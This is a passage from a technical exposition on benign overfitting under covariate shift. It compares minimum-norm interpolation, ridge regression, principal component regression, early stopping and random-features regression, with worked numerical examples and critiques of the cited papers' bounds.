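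Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) had already found this rate for a wide class of models with fewer coefficients than examples, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable, which in linear regression with normal noise is the same as least squares. Its excess risk on the target, measured in log-likelihood, is at most of order tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around the true coefficients on the source and target. In linear regression they are Σ_S/v² and Σ_T/v², so the noise variance v² cancels in the product I_T I_S⁻¹.

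Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm trained on the same source data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The ratio of target to source density may be unbounded. For example, if a single input is normal with variance 1 on the source and 4 on the target, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, but the trace is 4.

Someone who knew which ten directions mattered and discarded the rest would have an error of the same order under the same shift, so the interpolator's head noise does not come from interpolating. This conclusion assumes that the model class contains the true relation between inputs and labels. When it does not, Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood is no longer optimal. Weighting each example by the density ratio is then optimal in certain worst cases, provided the ratio is bounded.

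### Why only the source tail has to be spread out

The source tail can act as a ridge penalty and absorb the label noise only if it has many more than n directions of similar variance. If the running example's tail variance of 10 all lay in one direction, that direction would be an eleventh head direction, and eleven coefficients could not fit a hundred noisy labels.

The target variances in the tail only determine how much weight each fitted coefficient gets in the target error. The noise is spread thinly over 10,000 coefficients, so any direction chosen independently of the training data contains little of it. When the source variances λ_i in the tail are all equal, the tail noise on the target depends only on the sum of the target variances τ_i, no matter how unevenly that sum is divided among directions.

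The fourth factor does limit concentration. Since r_k is (γ + S)/λ_{k+1}, and λ_{k+1} is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_S,tail, the factor simplifies to

n‖Σ_T,tail‖/(γ + S).

It stays at or below 1 as long as no tail direction has a target variance above (γ + S)/n. In the running example this limit is 0.1, a hundred times the source variance of each tail direction. A source direction counts as head once its variance reaches this same limit.

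Tang and colleagues conclude that overparameterization makes the bias more robust to shifts in the tail, since a larger r_k permits a larger ratio of target to source variance. This is true of the ratio, but adding tail directions while holding S fixed shrinks the source variances, and the limit stays at 0.1. Adding these directions therefore does not improve this factor for a target whose tail variances are fixed in absolute terms.

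### Two targets with the same total tail variance

Two possible targets for the running example both leave the head unchanged and have a total tail variance of 10. The first spreads this variance evenly over the 10,000 tail directions, as the source does. The second has all of it in a single tail direction.

| Factor | Spread evenly | One tail direction |
|---|---|---|
| tr(T)/k | 1 | 1 |
| tr(U)/tr(V) | 0.01/0.01 = 1 | 0.01/0.01 = 1 |
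| ‖T‖ | 1 | 1 |
| n‖Σ_T,tail‖/(γ + S) | 100 × 0.001/10 = 0.01 | 100 × 10/10 = 100 |

The variance bound is the same for both. Tang and colleagues give a simpler, looser test based on the ratio of the two tail matrices' Frobenius norms. For the concentrated target that ratio is 10/0.1 = 100, so the simpler test would wrongly indicate that the variance is too large.

The average tail error doesn't show how much the error varies between training sets. Under the even target, it varies little because it averages over thousands of coefficients. Under the concentrated target, it depends on the square of one coefficient, and with normal noise it is nearly four times its average or more in about one training set in twenty.

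If all the signal is in the head, the bound on the bias rises from about 0.01 to about 1.01 times the squared signal size, which is no better than predicting zero for every input. Whether the actual error comes close to this upper bound depends on how the direction is chosen.

The interpolator shrinks the head signal by about 9 percent and uses the tail coefficients to fit the remainder on the training inputs. The squares of these tail coefficients sum to just under 0.1 times the squared signal size. If the target's one tail direction points exactly along the vector of these coefficients, a target variance of 10 in that direction makes the bias just under the squared signal size, which is close to the bound. But the vector depends on the training inputs, so nobody could know this direction before the data were drawn.

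With normally distributed inputs, all tail directions in the running example are statistically interchangeable, so a direction fixed in advance accounts for, on average, one ten-thousandth of the fitted vector's squared length. It adds just under 0.0001 times the squared signal size to the bias, which raises the total by about one percent. The chance that it accounts for at least half a percent of the squared length is less than one in a hundred billion. Averaged over training sets, the concentrated and even targets have exactly the same excess risk.

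The same calculation works for tails with unequal variances, if the coordinates are independent. A fixed source direction i with target variance τ_i adds about

τ_iλ_i (β_1²/λ_1 + … + β_k²/λ_k)/n

to the bias, whereas the corresponding part of the bound has γ + S in place of λ_i. The true contribution is smaller by a factor of at least r_k, and the theorem only applies when r_k exceeds n. A fixed direction without true signal therefore cannot come near the bound. The gap arises because the proof uses only the largest eigenvalue of Σ_T,tail, which protects against a target chosen after training to exploit the fitted coefficients. Tang and colleagues describe their result as sharp because it recovers the known sharp bounds in the two special cases above. They leave open a general lower bound to match it.

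### Signal in the tail

A fixed direction can exceed the stated bound if it carries true signal. The interpolator learns about 1 percent of any signal in the running example's tail, so nearly all of it counts as error on the target. That error is

β_tailᵀ Σ_T,tail β_tail,

where β_tail lists the true tail coefficients. This term appears in the preprint's proof but drops out of its final bias bound, where none of the remaining terms covers it. For a large variance in one signal-carrying direction, the true bias exceeds the stated expression by a factor of up to about r_k/n. That ratio can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed constant makes up the difference. The bias bound is safe once one adds the missing term, or when the tail has little or no signal on the target.

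Suppose the average of each of the 10,000 tail readings rises by one source standard deviation, about 0.03. This adds μμᵀ to the target matrix, where μ is the list of changes, and puts an extra variance of 10 in a single direction. The tail noise factor rises to 2 and the tail bias factor to 100.

Now let all the tail coefficients be equal and positive, and let the tail signal contribute 0.001 to the variance of the source labels. Losing this signal adds 0.001 to the expected squared error on the source. After the drift, the 10,000 small omissions all shift the prediction in the same direction and add about 10. The stated factors would allow an increase of only 0.001 × 101, or about 0.1, before constants. If the coefficients had random signs instead, the omissions would mostly cancel and would typically add around 0.002.

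### When the excess risk falls like 1/n

The bounds give an excess risk of order 1/n under the following conditions:

- The number of head directions k stays bounded, and R_k grows at least as fast as n². This makes both noise terms of order 1/n.
- The factors ‖T‖, tr(U)/tr(V) and n‖Σ_T,tail‖/(γ + S) stay bounded. The remaining factor, tr(T)/k, never exceeds ‖T‖.
- The head signal β_1²/λ_1 + … + β_k²/λ_k stays bounded.
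- The total penalty γ + S grows no faster than √n, so that the squared shrinkage ((γ + S)/n)² is at most of order 1/n.
- The tail signal λ_{k+1}β_{k+1}² + … + λ_dβ_d² is at most of order 1/n on the source. Because of the missing term, β_tailᵀΣ_T,tailβ_tail has to be that small on the target as well.

A bounded shift therefore changes the size of the error but not how fast it falls with more data. Tang and colleagues checked this in simulations with normally distributed inputs and the benign version of the running example, whose tail has n² directions of variance n^(−3/2). The ten head coefficients were equal, and their squares summed to 1. The tail had no signal, and the noise variance was 0.1.

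They fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to samples of various sizes and tested it on 1,000 target inputs, with ten repetitions per setting. They drew random target matrices and scaled them to fix the size of the shift. In one series, ‖T‖ was 5, 25 or 100 and tr(U)/tr(V) was 1. In the other, ‖T‖ was 1 and tr(U)/tr(V) was 5, 25 or 100. Larger shifts gave larger errors, but in every setting the excess risk fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. By the formulas above, a tail factor of 100 raises the tail noise at n = 100 from 0.001 to 0.1. The tail noise is then the largest part of the error, but it still halves whenever n doubles.

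These simulations support the rate for shifts that do not strongly favor one tail direction. The random tail matrices were unlikely to concentrate their variance, and Tang and colleagues did not control the fourth factor. The experiments also had no signal in the tail, so they could not reveal the missing bias term. The next section covers their lower bound for targets with much larger tail variance.

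### Noisy inputs and other models

*Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) also studies linear models on data with low-dimensional structure, but it assumes that the clean data lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace and that noise is added to the inputs. Tang and colleagues allow true variation, and even some signal, outside the head, and their model has noise only in the labels. They note that the earlier paper's error bound does not go to zero, so it cannot establish benign overfitting in the strict sense.

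Input noise also complicates the definition of covariate shift. Suppose a label depends on a clean reading with variance 1, and the model receives that reading plus noise of variance 0.1. The best coefficient on the noisy reading is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, times the true one. If the clean variance rises to 4 on the target, the best coefficient becomes 4/4.1, or about 0.98, times the true one. The relation between observed readings and labels therefore changes even though labels depend on the clean readings in the same way. A theorem that assumes the same β for the observed inputs on both distributions does not cover this case.

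Heavier-tailed training inputs can weaken the theorem's bounds by increasing L, since the bounds can grow like L². If one training input in the running example had a tail twice as long as usual, the tail's squared length would be 40 instead of 10. L would rise from about 1.5 to about 5, and L² would grow elevenfold, although one unusual example in a hundred would barely change the fit. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* gives another reason for caution, because it finds that for interpolators that minimise the sum of absolute coefficients, whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the inputs are normally distributed.

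*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) drops the sub-Gaussian assumption for the maximum-margin classifier, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The paper finds a previously unknown phase transition in the bounds on the classifier's test error when labels are noisy. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the analysis to classifiers with an intercept. The intercept adds conditions that depend on the covariance, but these don't change the threshold for benign overfitting when the noise has equal variance in every direction.

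Neither result concerns a shift between training and test inputs, and the four factors do not carry over directly. A classifier's error depends on how often its prediction has the wrong sign, which can differ between two target distributions with the same Σ_T. *Task Shift* (2025) studies a shift in the labels, where a minimum-norm interpolator trained on the signs of a linear function has to predict the function's values.

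Kernel methods amount to linear regression on a very large set of features, and work on them under covariate shift has mostly kept an explicit penalty. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), for example, studies random projections to reduce computation. In *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) keep minimum-norm interpolation but add a second training step. They identify a beneficial shift in which the source covariance is the target covariance multiplied by a constant greater than 1. For a model trained only on the source, this shift divides all four factors by that constant, compared with no shift.

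## Test inputs that vary where the training inputs hardly did

In the running example, label noise causes squared errors that sum to about 0.09 v² over the ten head coefficients and 9.1 v² over the 10,000 tail coefficients. The tail has 99 percent of the squared coefficient error but accounts for only 9 percent of the variance on the source, because its source variances are so small.

Bartlett and colleagues call low-variance directions "unimportant" for prediction. A model can fit label noise along these directions with little effect on its predictions, provided the inputs it is tested on also hardly vary along them. If the target inputs vary strongly along them, the coefficients that fit the noise produce large errors. Held-out source data cannot reveal this risk, but unlabelled target inputs can.

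One such direction adds little to the error. In the gas company's data, snow depth might hardly vary in the mild winter but vary a lot in the severe one. If it were one of the tail directions in the running example and its variance rose from 0.001 to 1, it would add about 0.0009 v² to the error. To double the source variance of 0.098 v², the tail would need about 108 units of extra variance, whereas the whole source tail has 10.

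### A target that varies equally in every direction

The simplest target of this kind has variance 1 in every direction, so that Σ_T is the identity matrix. Its effect follows from the variance bound that Mallinar and colleagues prove, with every target variance τ_i set to 1. The sum of λ_iτ_i over the tail is then just S, so the tail term nS/S² simplifies to n/S:

variance ≈ v² [ (1/λ_1 + … + 1/λ_k)/n + n/S ].

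In the running example this gives 0.1 v² + 10 v², or about 10 v², compared with 0.11 v² on the source. The near-exact formula gives 9.2 v² on the target and 0.098 v² on the source. Mallinar and colleagues' lower bound on the variance has the same form up to constants, so the n/S term does not come from a loose upper bound.

A short argument without unspecified constants leads to a similar conclusion. When Σ_T is the identity, the exact variance formula reduces to v² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹), which is v² times the sum of the reciprocals of the n eigenvalues of XXᵀ. These eigenvalues add up, on average, to n times the total source variance, and for a given total the sum of reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal. The average variance on this target is therefore at least

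v² n / (total source variance),

which is 5 v² in the running example.

When the largest source eigenvalue is scaled to 1, the source inputs have total variance r_0. The usual conditions for benign overfitting require r_0/n to go to zero, so the noise error on this target must grow without limit while the excess risk on the source goes to zero. In the benign version of the running example, where S = √n, raising n from 100 to 10,000 cuts the noise error on the source from 0.11 v² to 0.0011 v² and raises the noise error on the target from about 10 v² to 100 v².

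A larger tail sum reduces the noise in the tail coefficients, but it also shrinks the head signal more, and the tail coefficients that make up for the shrinkage now count in full. If all the signal lies in a head with variances of 1, the bias on this target is about S/n times the squared signal size ‖β‖². In the running example, that is about 0.10 ‖β‖², up from 0.01 ‖β‖² on the source. The sum of the two errors,

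v² n/S + ‖β‖² S/n,

is never below 2v‖β‖. As long as S is small compared with n, no choice of source tail makes the interpolator's excess risk on this target go to zero.

Adding more tail directions does not help either. A million directions of variance 0.00001 have the same tail sum as 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, and the tail term is 10 v² for both. Mallinar and colleagues show that a benign interpolator stays benign under the shift if the tail multiplier grows more slowly than R_k/n. But with the target variance fixed at 1, the multiplier grows as fast as R_k, and it always exceeds R_k/n by a factor of n/S.

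### How much of the damage is a matter of scale

This shift also raises the total variance of the inputs, from 20 on the source to 10,010 on the target. The same coefficient error produces a larger prediction error when the inputs are larger, so the difference between 0.11 v² and 10 v² is partly due to the size of the target inputs.

To remove that effect, one can shrink the target until its total variance is 20 again. Each direction then has a variance of about 0.002, and the noise error is 0.018 v², which is lower than on the source. By the definition used so far, the shift is now beneficial for the variance. But the label variance explained by the head signal also falls, from ‖β‖² to 0.002 ‖β‖². Relative to that signal, the noise error on the target is 9.2 v²/‖β‖² at either scale, about 94 times the source's 0.098 v²/‖β‖².

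With a noise variance of 0.1 and a squared signal size of 1, the excess risk on the unscaled target is about 1.02, with 0.92 from noise and 0.10 from bias. Predicting zero for every input would do slightly better, with an excess risk of 1. A ridge penalty of about 33 reduces the total to 0.21 because it shrinks the tail coefficients much more than the head coefficients.

### Why no ridge penalty fully repairs it

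With a ridge penalty γ, the tail noise on the identity target is about v² nS/(γ + S)², and the loss from shrinking the head is about ‖β‖²((γ + S)/n)². Raising γ reduces the noise and increases the loss in the same proportion, so their product stays at v²‖β‖² S/n. Their sum therefore cannot fall below

2v‖β‖ √(S/n).

This is 0.2 for the numbers just given, close to the 0.21 that the best penalty gives. If S stays constant as n grows, the lowest possible ridge error falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

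Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for one family of problems. The source has k head directions of variance 1 and about √n/C₂ tail directions of variance C₁/√n, where C₁ and C₂ are constants, so its tail sum stays near C₁/C₂ as n grows. The source has fewer active directions than examples when n is large, so no linear model can fit all the noisy labels. The theorem therefore describes a limit of ridge penalties, and the argument against interpolation depends instead on the n/S calculation.

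In the first example, the target distribution has variance 1 in each head direction and none in the tail, and all the signal is in the head. A penalty of γ = √n then gives an excess risk of order (v²k + ‖β‖²)/n. The fit misses a fraction of about 1/√n of each head coefficient, which adds about ‖β‖²/n to the risk. The noise in the tail coefficients doesn't affect predictions on this target.

When the target is the identity instead, the same penalty leaves a variance of at least a constant times v², however large n is. There are about √n tail coefficients, each with a noise variance of order v²/√n, and the target counts them all. For any positive penalty, the excess risk is at least of order

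min(‖β‖², v²)/√n.

The proof splits the penalties at n^(3/4). Below that value, the tail noise alone is of order v²/√n or more. Above it, shrinkage of the head alone adds at least ‖β‖²/(9√n) to the error.

Tang and colleagues describe 1/n as the rate that ridge regression achieves without a shift, but their result is for a target with no tail, whereas the source has one. On the source, a penalty of √n leaves tail noise of order 1/√n. The penalty that best balances noise against shrinkage there is of order n^(5/8), and it gives an excess risk of order n^(−3/4). The shift from the source to the identity target therefore worsens the best ridge rate from n^(−3/4) to n^(−1/2), a smaller change than the paper's wording suggests.

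### Principal component regression

Principal component regression avoids this trade-off by setting the tail coefficients to zero instead of shrinking them. In the version that Tang and colleagues analyse, there are 2n training examples and the method works as follows:

1. Compute the sample covariance matrix of the first n inputs.
2. Find its k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and make them the columns of a d × k matrix Û. They estimate the space that the head directions span.
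3. Replace each of the other n inputs x by the k numbers Ûᵀx.
4. Regress the labels of those n examples on the k numbers by ordinary least squares.
5. Multiply the k fitted coefficients by Û to get coefficients for the original inputs.

The first two steps use no labels, so unlabelled source inputs would work equally well. The resulting model does not interpolate, because k coefficients cannot fit n noisy labels exactly when k is smaller than n. The source tail therefore does not have to absorb noise and can have any number of directions.

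If Û recovered the head space perfectly, every tail coefficient would be exactly zero, and no amount of target variance in the tail could cause an error. In practice Û tilts slightly toward the tail. Let Δ be the sine of the largest angle between the estimated head space and the true one. When all the signal is in the head, Δ is small enough and n is large enough, Tang and colleagues show that up to constants

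excess risk ≲ v² tr(T)/n + ‖β‖² (λ_1/λ_k)² ‖Σ_T‖ Δ²,

where tr(T) is the sum of target-to-source variance ratios over the head, as before. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k coefficients. The second is the cost of the tilt, which the target magnifies by its largest variance, ‖Σ_T‖. The tilt in turn satisfies

Δ² ≲ (λ_1/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}))² · r_0/n,

up to a factor that depends on how often extreme inputs occur and on the probability with which the bound must hold.

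In their problem, k, r_0, the head variances and ‖Σ_T‖ all stay bounded as n grows, even though the target covariance is the identity. Both terms are then of order 1/n, the rate that no ridge penalty can reach.

The running example has a larger tail sum, and the gain there is less complete. When both stages use the same 100 training examples, principal component regression has an excess risk on the identity target of about 0.10 v² + 0.10 ‖β‖², compared with 9.2 v² + 0.10 ‖β‖² for the interpolator. Dropping the tail components removes nearly all of the noise term but none of the bias, because the estimated head directions tilt toward the tail as much as before. That bias is of order S/n. In the benign version of the example, where S grows like √n, the bias falls only like 1/√n, so benign overfitting on the source does not guarantee a 1/n rate for principal component regression.

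### The simulations

Tang and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations with the same head directions, signal and noise variance as in their tests of the interpolator. The source now had √n tail directions of variance 1/√n (with √n rounded down), and the target covariance was the identity matrix.

The excess risk of principal component regression fell like n^(−0.99). Among the four ridge penalties they tried, n^(3/4) gave the fastest decline, n^(−0.48). Both exponents are close to the theoretical values of −1 and −1/2. Some of the other penalties left an excess risk that did not fall toward zero. The formulas in this section explain the differences and give these approximate values for the same problem at n = 10,000:

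| Method | Main source of error | Change with n | Excess risk at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, γ = 10⁻⁸ | Tail noise | None | 0.1 |
| Ridge, γ = n^(1/2) | Tail noise | None | 0.025 |
| Ridge, γ = n^(3/4) | Shrinkage of the head | 1/√n | 0.009 |
| Ridge, γ = n | Shrinkage of the head | None | 0.25 |
| Principal component regression | Head noise and tilt | 1/n | 0.0002 |

These simulations favour principal component regression by design, since the signal lies entirely in the head, whose variance is far above the tail's. *On Model Identification and Out-of-Sample Prediction of Principal Component Regression* (2020) adds evidence from a different setting, reporting simulations with noisy inputs in which a single fitted model had roughly the same error on four test distributions. However, all four satisfied an assumption that ties the test inputs to the training inputs, and Tang and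 colleagues point out that the paper's theory requires strictly low-rank data. Under that requirement, the clean inputs have no tail in which a large shift could occur.

### Stopping gradient descent early

Like a hard cutoff, early-stopped gradient descent can beat ridge regression here. In a direction with variance λ, ridge regression misses a fraction γ/(nλ + γ) of the coefficient. This fraction falls slowly as λ rises, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the tail also noticeably shrinks the coefficients in the head. Gradient descent started from zero and stopped after a total step length of t misses a fraction of about e^(−tλ), which falls much faster.

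*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines how this difference affects risk when there is no shift. Under the paper's assumptions, which include independent input coordinates, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has an excess risk at most a constant factor above that of ridge regression. For some problems, ridge regression's excess risk is larger than gradient descent's by a power of n, even with the best penalty.

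Their theorems do not cover covariate shift, but a similar calculation applies to the simulated problem. With t = ½ ln n, gradient descent leaves about 1/√n of each head coefficient unfitted and has barely begun to fit the tail. Its excess risk on the identity target is of order (ln n)²/n, and is about 0.0005 at n = 10,000. That is higher than the excess risk of principal component regression but far lower than that of ridge regression with any of the four penalties.

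### What principal component regression requires

The method needs a clear gap between the head and tail variances. If the smallest head variance is 1 and the largest tail variance is 0.9, the bound on Δ² is about a hundred times as large as it would be if the tail variance were negligible. When the gap is this small, sampling error can mix a head direction with a tail direction, and the fit then drops part of the signal.

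Principal component regression also needs the right number of components. In the running example, keeping nine components instead of ten loses about a tenth of the signal if the head coefficients are equal. Keeping twenty adds about 0.85 v² of noise on the identity target but less than 0.001 v² on the source. Validation on source data would therefore detect that nine is too few but probably miss that twenty is too many, because the surplus components barely affect the source error. *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025) proposes a modification that reduces the bias from a hard cutoff, but its analysis covers only test data from the training distribution.

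Finally, the signal must lie almost entirely in the head. Tang and colleagues' full bound for the method accounts for signal in the tail with the term β_tailᵀ Σ_T,tail β_tail, which their ridge bound lacks, and another term for the distortion this signal causes in the head regression. Suppose the tail signal in the running example contributes 0.001 to the variance of the source labels. Omitting it adds 0.001 to the error on the source and 1 to the error on the identity target. Interpolating instead would recover almost none of this signal and bring back the tail noise.

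## The exact error of random-features regression under covariate shift

The bounds for linear models leave their constants unspecified and do not apply to a network with a nonlinear layer. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derived the exact limiting error for one simple network of this kind.

The network has two layers, and training changes only the second. The first layer turns an input x into N features, where N is the network's width. Feature j is σ(w_jᵀx/√d), where w_j is a list of d independent standard normal weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer is ridge regression with penalty γ on these features, each divided by √N.

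The inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ_S on the source and Σ_T on the target. The labels follow y = xᵀβ/√d + ε, where the entries of β are independent standard normal draws. The signal therefore has no preferred direction, unlike in the earlier examples, where most of it lay in the head.

Tripuraneni and colleagues work in the proportional limit, where the sample size n, the input dimension d and the width N all grow while the aspect ratio φ = d/n and the ratio N/n stay fixed. The excess risk then normally converges to a positive constant, so an exact fit to noisy labels is tempered rather than benign.

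As before, λ_i is the source variance along the i-th eigenvector of Σ_S, and τ_i is the target variance along the same eigenvector. Tripuraneni and colleagues call τ_i an overlap coefficient. The pairs (λ_i, τ_i) make up the joint spectrum, and the shift affects the error only through them. The off-diagonal entries of Σ_T in this eigenbasis don't affect the error because the random signs of β cancel their effect on the bias and, for the reason given earlier, they have no effect on the average variance. Below, avg[·] is the average over all d directions, so avg[λ] and avg[τ] are the overall scales of the source and target inputs.

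### Why the model learns only a linear function

With 1,000 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, a linear function has 1,000 unknown coefficients and a general quadratic form has 500,500. In the proportional limit, the number of examples n grows in proportion to the input dimension d, so there are enough examples to determine the linear coefficients but not the quadratic ones. Any nonlinear part of the true function affects the fit like additional label noise. For a wide class of nonlinear true functions, the limiting error is therefore the same as for a linear one. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true function is linear.

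This assumption matters more under covariate shift. Suppose the label includes the cube of a normally distributed reading with variance λ. The best linear approximation to the cube has slope 3λ, so doubling the variance on the target doubles the best slope, even though the relation between reading and label is unchanged. The formulas below leave out this source of error.

### How the nonlinearity acts as a ridge penalty

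For a typical weight vector, z = w_jᵀx/√d is roughly normal with variance s = avg[λ]. The feature then splits into three parts:

σ(z) = constant + b·z + remainder.

The slope b is the average of zσ(z) divided by s, which makes the remainder uncorrelated with z. Let h be the variance of the remainder. For ReLU with s = 1, b is 1/2 and h is about 0.091.

Ridge regression depends on the features only through the n × n matrix of inner products between training examples. When the network is very wide, the remainders contribute h to each diagonal entry. They contribute almost nothing elsewhere, because two different high-dimensional inputs are nearly at right angles and their remainders are nearly uncorrelated. The constant part only supplies an intercept. With the penalty added, the matrix is approximately

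b² · [XXᵀ/d + (γ/b² + ω)·I], with ω = h/b².

This is the matrix for linear ridge regression on the inputs divided by √d, with an effective penalty of

γ_eff = γ/b² + ω.

For ReLU with s = 1, ω = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, so the network has a sizeable built-in penalty even when γ = 0 and it fits every noisy label exactly. This penalty comes from the nonlinear remainders, which also absorb the label noise. In the linear model, the many small tail directions produced the same kind of penalty by adding S to the diagonal.

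*Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices* (2026) describes Gaussian equivalence, the general principle that, in the proportional limit, the training and test errors of a random-features model match those of a linear model with normally distributed features. Earlier papers had proved this in several settings.

### The error formula

At finite width, the randomness of the first layer adds further error. Theorem 5.1 of Tripuraneni and colleagues gives the total error for any width and penalty. The version below rewrites their formula in terms of κ, the quantity that appeared in the near-exact formula for the interpolator. It assumes that source and target have the same scale, as does a shorter paper, *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (2021). Computing the error takes three steps.

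1. Compute b, h and ω from σ and the scale s.
2. Guess a value for κ and compute m_i = κ/(λ_i + κ) for each direction, along with

   u = ½ · [1 − N/n + √((1 − N/n)² + 4(N/n)γφ/(b²κ))].

   Replace κ by φ(ω + avg[λm])/(1 − u), and repeat until κ settles.
3. Substitute the results into the formulas for bias and variance.

Here m_i is the fraction of the true coefficient in direction i that the average fitted model misses, and u is zero when the fit is exact. The bias is

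B_T = avg[τm²] on the target and B_S = avg[λm²] on the source.

With q = N/n − 1 + u, the variance on the target is

(φ/κ) · [ (v² + avg[λm])(ω + B_S)(ω + avg[τm]) + q(v² + B_S)·avg[τλm²]/φ + u(ω + B_T)·avg[λ²m²]/φ ]

divided by

(N/n)γ/b² + (q + u)(ω + B_S).

This variance includes the effects of random training inputs and first-layer weights as well as label noise. The target variances τ appear only in the last step, so one solution for κ works for every target of the same scale. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that simulations with 512 input dimensions closely matched the theorem.

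As the width N goes to infinity, the formulas simplify to

κ = φ(γ_eff + avg[λm])

error on the target = B_T + (v² + B_S) · avg[τλm²] / (κ(γ_eff + B_S)).

This is exactly the error of linear ridge regression with penalty γ_eff. B_S is added to the noise variance v² because signal that the model fails to learn disturbs the training labels as noise does. At finite width with γ = 0 and N above n, another term proportional to n/(N − n) appears. The next section covers its effect on robustness.

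### A two-level example

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate their results with a source that has two levels of variance, α and 1/α. A fraction 1/(1 + α) of the directions has the higher variance, α, which makes the average variance 1. The target variance in each direction is proportional to λ^θ, rescaled to average 1, where λ is the source variance in that direction and θ is called the shift power. There is no shift at θ = 1. Larger values emphasise the high-variance directions, and smaller values emphasise the low-variance ones.

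The effect is easiest to see in ordinary least squares with more examples than dimensions, which has no bias. In the proportional limit, the exact error given earlier tends to

v² · φ/(1 − φ) · avg[τ/λ].

With α = 2, a third of the directions have variance 2 and the rest have variance 1/2. With φ = 0.5 there are two examples per dimension, and φ/(1 − φ) is 1. At θ = 0 the target variance is 1 in every direction, so the error is

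v² · (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 2) = 1.5 v².

At θ = 2, the target variances are 8/3 and 1/6, and the error is v² · (1/3 × 4/3 + 2/3 × 1/3), or about 0.67 v².

We can compare this with an infinitely wide ReLU network with no explicit penalty on the same problem. Iterating from a guess of κ = 0.5 gives 0.332, 0.296, 0.287 and 0.284, and converges to 0.283. The model misses 12 percent of each coefficient in the high-variance directions and 36 percent in the low-variance ones. The formulas then give the last two columns of the table.

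| θ | Target variances | Least squares error | Wide ReLU bias | Wide ReLU variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 and 0.17 | 0.67 v² | 0.028 | 0.016 + 0.29 v² |
| 1 (no shift) | 2 and 0.5 | 1.00 v² | 0.054 | 0.019 + 0.36 v² |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.50 v² | 0.092 | 0.025 + 0.46 v² |

Although the network fits every noisy label and least squares doesn't, label noise adds less than half as much error to the network's predictions as to those of least squares on all three targets. But the network fails to learn part of the signal, so its total error is lower than that of least squares only when the noise variance exceeds about 0.12, on a scale where the signal contributes 1 to the variance of the source labels.

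### Easier and harder shifts

In the example, both models do worse as the target moves towards directions that varied little on the source. Tripuraneni and colleagues turn this into a general ordering. Take two targets with variances τ⁽¹⁾ and τ⁽²⁾ for the same source. The first is easier than the second if

- the ratio τ⁽¹⁾/τ⁽²⁾ never falls as the source variance λ rises, and
- the average of τ⁽¹⁾ is no larger than the average of τ⁽²⁾.

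If several directions have the same source variance, the ratio compares their average target variances. A shift is hard if the target is harder than the source, and easy if the target is easier. This definition involves only the inputs, not the model.

For least squares, the ordering determines which error is larger, because the error is proportional to avg[τ/λ] and 1/λ is largest in the directions where the harder target has relatively more variance. The Harris inequality makes this precise, since under it the average product of a rising and a falling function is at most the product of their averages. The same argument works for the bias of random features, because the missed fraction m also falls as λ rises. A harder shift therefore never has a lower bias when the source and target scales are equal.

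However, shifting target variance into weaker directions can reduce the variance of the predictions. In the infinite-width formula, each direction's target variance is weighted in proportion to λm², where λ is the direction's source variance. This weight is largest at λ = κ and falls on either side, so the reduction can occur when many source variances are below κ and target variance moves into still weaker directions. The model has learnt so little in those directions that its coefficients there hardly respond to noise.

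Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the total error still follows the ordering if the noise variance v² is at most ω. They also show that it can fail with more noise, in an example with four input dimensions and 16 ReLU features per training example. The source has two levels with α = 4, and the penalty is close to zero. For this case the formula gives the following total errors:

| Noise variance | Easy shift (θ = 2) | Hard shift (θ = −2) |
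|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.65 |

The condition v² ≤ ω is stricter than necessary for very wide networks. In the infinite-width formula, the total weight on a direction's target variance decreases as λ increases if v² is at most 2γ_eff + B_S. For the source in this example, that limit is about 1.09, three times ω. In the two-level example with α = 2, every source variance exceeds κ, so at infinite width no amount of noise reverses the order.

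### When the overall scale changes

If source and target inputs differ in overall scale, the slope b differs too. Let ξ be the slope at the target scale divided by the slope at the source scale. The average model's coefficient in direction i is then ξ(1 − m_i) times the true one, and the bias becomes

avg[τ(1 − ξ(1 − m))²].

With ReLU, b is 1/2 at every scale, so ξ is always 1. With an S-shaped function such as the error function erf, b is proportional to 1/√(1 + 2s), because larger inputs more often reach the flat parts of the curve. If the source variance is 1 and the target variance is 1/4, ξ is √2. The features respond more strongly to changes in the target inputs than they did in training, so a coefficient that the model had otherwise learnt perfectly is 41 percent too large. If the target variance is instead 4, the coefficient is 42 percent too small.

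For unequal scales, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that a harder shift raises the bias if ξ is at most 1 for both targets and no larger for the harder target than for the easier one. For the total error, they also require v² ≤ ω and two conditions on the features. The variance of a feature's linear part must be at least as large on the harder target as on the easier one, and so must the size of the remainder relative to the linear part. ReLU meets all the scale conditions automatically, since rescaling its inputs only rescales its outputs. The error function meets them if neither target has a smaller scale than the source.

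Tripuraneni and colleagues defend the assumption of equal scales by noting that practitioners routinely standardise their inputs. But dividing the target inputs by a different number than the source inputs also changes the coefficients that link them to the labels, so the standardised problem is no longer one of pure covariate shift.

### Shifts without an order

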